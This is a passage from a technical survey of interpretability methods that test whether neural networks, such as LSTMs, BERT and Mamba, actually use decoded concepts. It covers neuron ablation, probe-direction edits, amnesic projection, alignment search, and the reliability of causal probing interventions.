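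Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current value of the property and μ₂ is its average for the desired value. With β = −1 the result is μ₂, and a more negative β moves it past μ₂. The table gives the best results for English to Spanish.

| Intended change | Neurons set | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense to present | 1 | 67 |
| Present tense to past | 1 | 49 |
| Number | 5 | 37 |
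| Gender | 5 | 21 |

The best setting for tense lowered the BLEU score by only about 2 points. Setting more neurons did not improve the results for gender, and the team suspects that number and gender are spread more widely across neurons than tense. In many of the failures for tense, the translated word had no recognisable tense. This happened 25% of the time for past to present and 42% of the time for present to past.

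A change from "supported" to "supports" is better evidence of use than a drop in BLEU, because it is the specific effect expected from changing a tense neuron. But in hand-picked examples, changing the tense took a value of −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, far outside the normal range of −1 to 1. Too large a value can make the translation meaningless. Setting a number neuron to 0.125 changed the plural translation of "the interested parties" to the correct singular "la parte interesada", but setting it to 0.5 produced "gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but makes no sense.

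### Are the most readable neurons the most important?

Dalvi and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking in an English–French translation network by zeroing neurons in ranked order. Following the ranking from probes for parts of speech or word meaning hurt translation less than following the ranking from correlations between networks, but more than starting from the bottom of the correlation ranking. This suggests that the neurons most useful for decoding grammar matter to translation, but that others matter more.

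Morcos and colleagues found an even weaker connection in image classifiers, which are not recurrent. They measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class of image with

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average value for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to a single class. In a network trained on handwritten digits, its rank correlation with the damage from ablating the neuron was only 0.095. In one trained on small photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Measuring a neuron's mutual information with the class gave similar results.

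Later work qualified this. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that a study that ablated many neurons together found class-preferring neurons beneficial, perhaps because the others can compensate for the loss of any single one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation can't show whether a network had to develop such neurons. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised class preference during training, networks did not need it, and some did better without it. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that these neurons matter during the first passes through the data.

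The result of an ablation also depends on which outcome is measured, and a fair test of a concept measures performance on that concept. Switching off a neuron that only helps to recognise one of 1,000 equally common classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network can't recognise that class without it.

Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, ran such a test on an LSTM of 50 neurons that labels names in text. It uses nine labels, two for each of four kinds of name (beginning and continuation) and one for words outside names. Neuron i contributes its hidden value times its output weight, Wᵢⱼhᵢ, to the score of label j. Its "sensitivity" to the label is its average contribution where the LSTM predicts that label minus its average contribution elsewhere. Neuron 10, for instance, has a sensitivity of 1.05 to the beginning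 of a miscellaneous name and at most 0.18 to any other label.

When Xin and colleagues zeroed neurons in order of their sensitivity to one label, accuracy on that label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Some neurons served two labels. Neuron 38 was among the top ten for both the beginning of a place name and the continuation of an organisation's name, and removing it lowered accuracy on both. These results follow partly from how sensitivity is defined, since zeroing a neuron subtracts exactly the contribution that gave it a high rank. They confirm which neurons the output layer uses for each label but not what those neurons represent, which Xin and colleagues say remains unclear.

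How much a network depends on a few neurons also varies with the task. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) examines LSTMs of 128 neurons. Some neurons dominated in networks trained on carbon dioxide levels and on handwritten digits, but in a network trained on proteins, removing any single neuron did about the same damage.

### Backup neurons and damage for other reasons

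Ablating neurons one at a time underestimates the importance of any neuron that has a backup. If two neurons hold the same number and the network needs only one of them, removing either has no effect, but removing both severely harms performance. Morcos and colleagues point out that training with dropout encourages a network to duplicate information, though only enough to withstand the fraction of neurons switched off during training.

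The Italian experiments could also miss such a pair, because they combined neurons according to the damage caused by ablating each one alone, and neither neuron in the pair would rank highly. Testing every pair among 1,300 neurons would take 844,350 ablations, and every triple about 365 million.

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) therefore learns the set instead of enumerating candidates. It replaces the state h with

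ĥ = (1 − m) ∘ h + m ∘ b,

where b contains replacement values and the mask m is 1 for the neurons to replace and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts the mask so that replacing a small share of neurons, such as 1% to 5%, reliably changes the probability of a word that depends on the chosen grammatical rule. This can find neurons that work only as a group. But a search that rewards changes in the output may also select neurons that can push the verb towards the wrong form without normally carrying the subject's number.

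Harm from an ablation also doesn't show which concept the neuron encodes. Removing a neuron that tracks position, for example, could impair agreement just because the LSTM loses information about where it is in the sentence. The evidence is stronger for the number neurons because the damage depends on the subject's number and its distance from the verb, and because their output weights separate singular from plural verbs. But the published ablations of neurons 776 and 988 measured only agreement, so they don't show whether these neurons also serve other functions.

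## Changing a decoded direction: testing use when no single neuron carries the concept

Lakretz and colleagues could test grammatical number by ablation because their LSTM carried it over long distances in very few neurons. Most concepts involve many neurons that also carry other information, and switching them all off would damage much more than the concept. Researchers can instead change the hidden state along one direction without changing anything at right angles to it. The direction usually comes from a probe, so the result depends on how they fit the probe and how they edit the state.

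### Nudging the state towards the right number

Giulianelli and colleagues had found that some agreement errors begin with a poorly encoded subject, so they tried to repair the encoding. They trained four probes for the verb's number, one each for h and c in each of the two layers. After the LSTM read the subject of a test sentence, they paused it, computed how each probe's error would change with the state, and moved the state slightly in the direction that reduced the error. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

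For a logistic probe the update has a simple form. Let z be 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and let p = σ(w·s + b) be the probability that the probe gives to "plural". The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the state s is (p − z)w, so the update is

s′ = s + η(z − p)w, with η = 0.5.

The update is larger when the probe's prediction is further from the right answer. Suppose the subject is plural, p is 0.3 and ‖w‖² is 4. The update adds 0.35w, which raises w·s + b from −0.85 to 0.55 and p from 0.3 to 0.63.

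The LSTM's accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences. The first gain amounts to only three of 41 sentences. The second amounts to 18 of 369, which is better evidence. Before the edit, for example, the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" following "An official estimate issued in 2003". After the edit, it gave "suggests" about twice the probability of "suggest".

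The edit comes at least three words before the verb, so its effect has to last through several updates of the state. Probes trained on the LSTM's components, including the gates, which were not edited, stayed more accurate for the rest of the sentence, and some improved further. The edit therefore seems to have changed information that the LSTM carries forward.

As a control, the team compared how well the LSTM predicted a small corpus with and without the edits, and found no strong differences. They did not report pushing the state towards the wrong grammatical number, which should make the LSTM choose wrong verbs where it had chosen correct ones, or making equally large changes along other directions. The edit needs the correct answer in advance, so it can't improve the LSTM in ordinary use. It comes close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, which also relies on the true label.

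### Projecting a concept out

Removing a concept doesn't require a choice of new value. For a probe with weights w, the projection

s′ = s − (w·s / ‖w‖²)w

makes w·s′ zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. In the bracket network of two neurons, the probe for depth has the weights (10, −10), and the state at step 5 is (0.3, 0.2). Here w·s is 1 and ‖w‖² is 200, so the projection gives (0.25, 0.25), and the network stops predicting a closing bracket. Projecting out length, with the weights (10, 10), gives (0.05, −0.05). The depth is still 1 and the prediction stays the same.

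In a large network, one projection is rarely enough to remove a concept, because other directions carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear probe, projected out its directions, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a transformer, and measured how well the model still predicted words. Each round removes about as many directions as the concept has labels, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions.

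The table gives accuracies in per cent. The intact model predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Concept | Directions removed | Probe before removal | Commonest label | Words, concept removed | Words, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
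| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

These results need to be compared with the effect of removing random directions. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but it removed 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random ones lowered accuracy by 82 points. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependencies matter for word prediction, but this 5-point difference supports the claim only weakly. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger, because removing them lowered accuracy by 28 points more than the random control for the 12 tags and by 44 points more for the 45 tags.

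A linear probe decoded the start and end of phrases well, but removing this information from BERT did not harm its predictions when it could see the word it had to predict. When the team hid the word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so the last layer may make slight use of phrase ends. Earlier layers may also have used phrase boundaries before the team removed them.

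Another control tests whether the projection removed other concepts too. The team gave BERT the correct label of the removed concept as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word prediction recovered to at least 92.7% for every concept except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%, so that projection had evidently removed other information along with the dependency labels.

Projecting a direction out of a recurrent network's state once may not remove the concept for long, since the next update can restore it from the input or from other parts of the state. Researchers therefore have to repeat the projection at every step, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did when they removed two directions from a GRU's state. In an LSTM, researchers would need to apply projections to both the hidden state h and the cell state c.

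### Swapping values between two inputs

A state without grammatical number may match no real sentence. Swapping avoids part of this problem by using values that the network produces itself. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces the base state's value along a direction v of length 1 with the source's value:

s′ = s_base + (v·s_source − v·s_base)v.

For example, the base could be "the boy near the car" and the source "the boys near the car". If v carries grammatical number, the network should continue the base sentence with a plural verb after the change.

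Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example in which swapping single neurons fails. A small network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the base (0, 1) the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. For the source (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. If h₁ contained the first input, copying it from the source would make the base answer "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

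The neurons' values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The state's component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is exactly x₁. Swapping that component adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base state, giving (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true".

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns such directions. A rotation matrix R turns the state so that its first k coordinates should hold the concept, and a matrix D selects those coordinates:

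s′ = R⁻¹(D R s_source + (1 − D) R s_base).

Gradient descent adjusts R, while the network's own weights stay frozen, so that the output after a swap matches what a proposed algorithm would give. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps where the two match. In the original method, the researcher tries several values of k, the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies alignment search to how language models choose pronouns.

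Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used it on GRUs and LSTMs. Their networks read up to 20 items and then produced the same number of response symbols. The proposed algorithm keeps one count, which rises while the network reads and falls while it responds. If a network has read three items and its count is replaced with the count from a sequence of eight, it should produce eight responses. When items and responses used different symbols, swapping this count worked much better than swaps based on an algorithm with separate counts for items and responses.

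In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons correlated closely with the count. Swapping both gave the predicted output 39.9% of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. A learned linear map that placed the count in a single dimension reached 82.6%. Some of that difference may arise because the two neurons belong to the hidden state h, while the search for the linear map also covers the cell state c.

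A more flexible search can succeed without showing which algorithm the network uses. When items and responses used the same symbol, rotations worked poorly for the GRUs. Grant and colleagues then allowed R to be any invertible linear map from a broad family, and accuracy rose above 95% for both the algorithm with one count and the rival with two, probably because subtracting one of the two counts from the other gives the single count. Causal tests with flexible maps therefore have a problem similar to that of powerful probes, which may compute a concept that the network itself has not computed.

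Even a perfect score on a swap test can mislead about which concept a direction carries. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". They found a part of the state that seemed to encode whether the first word implies the second, because swapping its values between examples had the expected effect every time. Further analysis showed that this part contained the identities of the two words, so swapping it also swapped the relation between them.

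A network may use a concept even when the search for its direction fails. The search failed on the smallest GRUs that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences, because those networks store tokens by magnitude.

### When an accurate probe points the wrong way

Alignment search needs a proposed algorithm and many runs of the network, while a probe needs only recorded states and labels. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, investigated when a probe's direction is good enough for interventions. For linear regression, this depends heavily on the penalty λ on large weights.

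They describe the states by their principal components, directions whose values are uncorrelated across the dataset. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let aⱼ be the value of example j along one direction and zⱼ the value of the concept, both with their averages subtracted. The probe's weight w on that direction minimises

Σ(w·aⱼ − zⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative, 2Σaⱼ(w·aⱼ − zⱼ) + 2λw, to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

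w = Σaⱼzⱼ / (Σaⱼ² + λ) = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the direction's values and the concept. Even an unrelated direction has some covariance with the concept by chance, typically σₐσ_z/√n, where σₐ and σ_z are the two standard deviations. Without a penalty, the division by σₐ² turns this into a weight of about σ_z/(σₐ√n). The less the direction varies, the larger this weight becomes.

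A made-up example with 10,000 examples and a concept with a variance of 1 shows how severe this can be:

| | Direction the network uses | Quiet direction it doesn't use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.001 |
| Covariance with the concept | 1.6 | 0.00001 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 1.6 / 4 = 0.40 | 0.00001 / 0.000001 = 10 |
| Weight with λ = 100 | 1.6 / 4.01 = 0.40 | 0.00001 / 0.010001 = 0.001 |

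Without the penalty (λ = 0), the quiet direction, which the network doesn't use, has 25 times the weight of the useful one. This hardly affects the decoded value, because the quiet direction typically contributes only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, while the useful one contributes 0.8. But it makes the probe unsuitable for editing. The smallest edit that raises the decoded value by 1 is w/‖w‖². Without the penalty, this edit moves the useful direction by only 0.004 and the quiet one by 0.1, which is 100 times its standard deviation. With λ = 100, it moves the useful direction by 2.5.

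Emneby and colleagues tested this on two transformers. The first is a four-layer toy model trained on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the transformer has to track the probability of each hidden state. The correct prediction for any set of probabilities is known exactly, so the team could steer the transformer towards chosen probabilities and measure the error in its output. In the second, Llama-2-7B, they swapped a direction for birth year between two people and compared the model's expected decade with the source person's.

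| Model | Source of the direction | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Angle to the learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Regression, λ = 0 | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Regression, λ = 0 | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
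| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

All errors are mean squared errors. In both models, the probe that decoded best was useless for intervention. On Llama-2-7B its error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The ridge probe nearly matched alignment search, but control was only partial on Llama-2-7B, where an error of 7.1 corresponds to a typical miss of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without an edit.

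Testing on held-out data does not reliably expose the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new data. But on the toy model, the unpenalised probe decoded held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, even though edits along the unpenalised probe's direction did almost nothing. Chance covariance can't explain the main toy result, because the team fitted that probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. One direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the squared weight. The formula inflates that direction's covariance whatever its source, which the team leaves open.

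They chose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest error after intervention. The decoding error on the fitting data rose steadily with λ, so it did not indicate which value was best. The successful probes did not simply match the highest-variance directions. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction had a variance of 3.8 and put little weight on a component with a variance of 25,570.

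The derivation concerns regression, so it applies to recorded LSTM states as well as to transformers. A regression that decodes sentence length almost perfectly from 1,000 neurons may still give a poor direction for changing the length. Chance covariances can even be larger in recurrent states, because neighbouring steps are similar. They would be about four times as large as with independent examples for the slowly decaying cell described earlier, if the label stays the same throughout each sequence.

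Ridge regression has worked in experiments, but it may not work on other networks. A recurrent network could amplify a low-variance direction over many steps and depend on it, in which case a strong penalty would hide a direction the network uses. The theory also covers only quantities such as length, whereas most probes of LSTMs classify categories such as singular and plural.

### Reading and editing Mamba's recurrent state

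A Mamba model's residual stream passes a vector for the current word from layer to layer, while its recurrent states carry information from earlier words. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for concepts in both without training probes on labels. They measured how small changes in a layer's state affect the model's final layer at the current and later words, and averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a direction in the state for each word in the vocabulary. Changing the state along that direction tends to make the model output that word.

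They tested these directions on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. On Mamba-2, the recurrent state revealed the concepts better than the residual stream in all six. In one prompt, the question is what lies across the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle. Although the prompt doesn't mention Seattle, "Seattle" ranked first in one layer's recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during the words "its northern border".

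To test control, Wang and Reid used prompts such as "Name a country", where a model might answer "Canada", and tried to change the answer to "Brazil". Let a and b be directions of length 1 for the old and new words. An older edit and their own are

s′ = s + (s·a)(b − a) and s′ = s + |s·a|(b − a).

The absolute value matters when s·a is negative. If s·a is −2, the older edit adds −2(b − a), which pushes the state away from "Brazil". The new edit instead adds 2(b − a). An edit counted as successful if the new word entered the model's top five predictions. The table shows edits to the recurrent state alone.

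| Model | Trials | Older edit | New edit | New edit, random directions | Two-hop answers with the new edit, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 32 | 290 | 0 | 1 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 0 | 258 | 0 | 2 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 115 | 662 | 3 to 10 | 16 |

On Mamba-2, editing the same directions produced no successes with the older formula and 258 with the newer one. Someone who tried only the older one might have concluded that the model doesn't use these directions. Reversing the newer edit also produced no successes, so the effect depends on direction as well as size. Wang and Reid applied the edits at every position of the prompt and in many layers, so the edits could accumulate. A much smaller edit of fixed relative size succeeded in only 49 trials, though it improved the new word's rank in 332.

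The last column of the table shows how often the model reasons with the new concept. After an edit from "Einstein" to "Newton", for example, a question about the person's first name should give "Isaac". Only Mamba-3 shows a clear effect, since each model gave the new answer once in 90 trials even without an edit. The models often answered with the new concept, such as "Newton", instead. Much of the success in the first test may therefore come from the edit making the model more likely to output a particular word.

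Wang and Reid also removed up to ten of the most active word directions from Mamba-2's state in each edited layer and at each position. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct, so the model didn't need those directions for these answers, even though it responded strongly to edits along word directions. The residual stream may have supplied the same information, or the state may have kept it along other directions.

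*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports another problem with locating a function in Mamba-2. The model's recurrent state is divided into parts called heads, each with one gate that controls how strongly a word overwrites that part. Some gates react especially strongly at boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line. Jiang and Zhang used this signal to select heads in two ways. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, each method selected 254 heads, but only 13 heads were in both sets.

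They silenced each set and measured how much higher the prediction loss was than when they silenced random sets of the same size. For the first words of a text, the loss was 1.70 nats higher with one set and 2.40 with the other. For predicting new lines, it was 6.79 and 7.34 nats higher. (An increase of one nat divides the probability of the correct word by about 2.7.) Either set, tested alone, would have looked like the only location of the function.

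The small overlap explains only part of this. Without the 13 shared heads, the first set still raised the loss on the first words by 0.82 nats and the second had no clear effect there, but both sets still had an effect on new lines, of 6.58 and 1.68 nats.

A probe can also find important components by following a signal that contributes little to their importance. Silencing the output of the heads found this way raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, but changing the signal that led to them, the part of the gate that depends on the input, altered it by at most 0.16 nats.

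### Decodable but inert, influential but hard to decode

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found cases within one network where information could be decoded but was not used, and cases where it was used but could not be decoded. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in an image. The transformer has one vector for each image patch and a summary vector that produces the answer. They used linear probes to try to decode the total count from each kind of vector, and tested each kind's influence by swapping vectors between two images.

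In the last layers, probes decoded the count from the patches with shapes more than 90% of the time, but swapping those patches no longer changed the answer, probably because the information needed had already reached the summary vector. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from the same patches, yet swapping one could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images had the same shape at that place. Similarly, probes decoded the count from the summary vector with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping it affected the answer only in the last layers.

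The influential patches seem to have carried partial information. In one test with three shapes, copying a patch from the full image into an image with a single shape raised the answer only to 2. A probe for the exact total would score badly on such a patch, even though the network uses it to compute the total.

Both mismatches can also occur in a recurrent network. The state can still contain a subject's number after the last verb that depends on it, when the information has no further effect. Earlier in the sentence, the state may hold a partial result that later steps complete. The effect of a swap therefore depends as much on when it is made as on which direction is swapped.

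### Incomplete edits and side effects

An edit can show whether a network uses a concept only if it changes that concept and little else. If traces of the concept remain, a network that depends on it may continue as before, making the concept look unused. If the edit also damages other information, an unused concept may look important. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They edited the grammatical number of the subject in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door" and checked whether the number of the intervening noun, "keys", stayed the same.

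They checked the edited states with separate probes, trained on other sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. Let δ be the distance between two sets of probabilities, half the sum of their absolute differences. When an edit sets a new value, its completeness is

C = 1 − δ(probe's output after the edit, intended output).

When an edit removes a concept with k values, the intended output gives each value the same probability, and multiplying the distance by k/(k − 1) keeps the range of C at 0 to 1. A second score, K, measures how little the edit changes the probe's output for the other noun. Reliability is the harmonic mean of C and K, 2CK/(C + K), which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing would have a perfect K but a very low C.

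| Edit to BERT's last layer | Completeness | Other noun left intact | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets the opposite number (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient of a non-linear probe, sets the opposite number (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Repeated projection, removes number (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Another linear removal method (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the projection method from amnesic probing. It would score 0.33 for completeness if the separate probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of 83% after the removal. AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP but pushes the state to the other side of their decision boundaries, and it was much more reliable. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because changing "boy" to "boys" corresponds to a real sentence, while no English sentence has a subject without number. The separate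 probes were not trained on states with number removed, so INLP's low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

No method was reliable in every layer. Gradient edits with non-linear probes did better than AlterRep in the first nine layers and worse in the last three. More reliable edits tended to have larger effects on BERT's choice of verb.

Swaps reduce the risk of unnatural values but don't eliminate it. Each value along the swapped direction occurs naturally, but its combination with the rest of the base state may not. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that unnatural values can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Alignment search could find a direction that works through such a pathway, because it rewards any direction that produces the intended output.

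In a recurrent network, side effects can also grow after the edit, because each update mixes the changed part of the state with the rest. An edit that leaves the other noun's number intact at one step may alter it three words later. Checking the separate probes at every step up to the output would detect this and also show whether the network had restored the original value before the edit could affect the answer.
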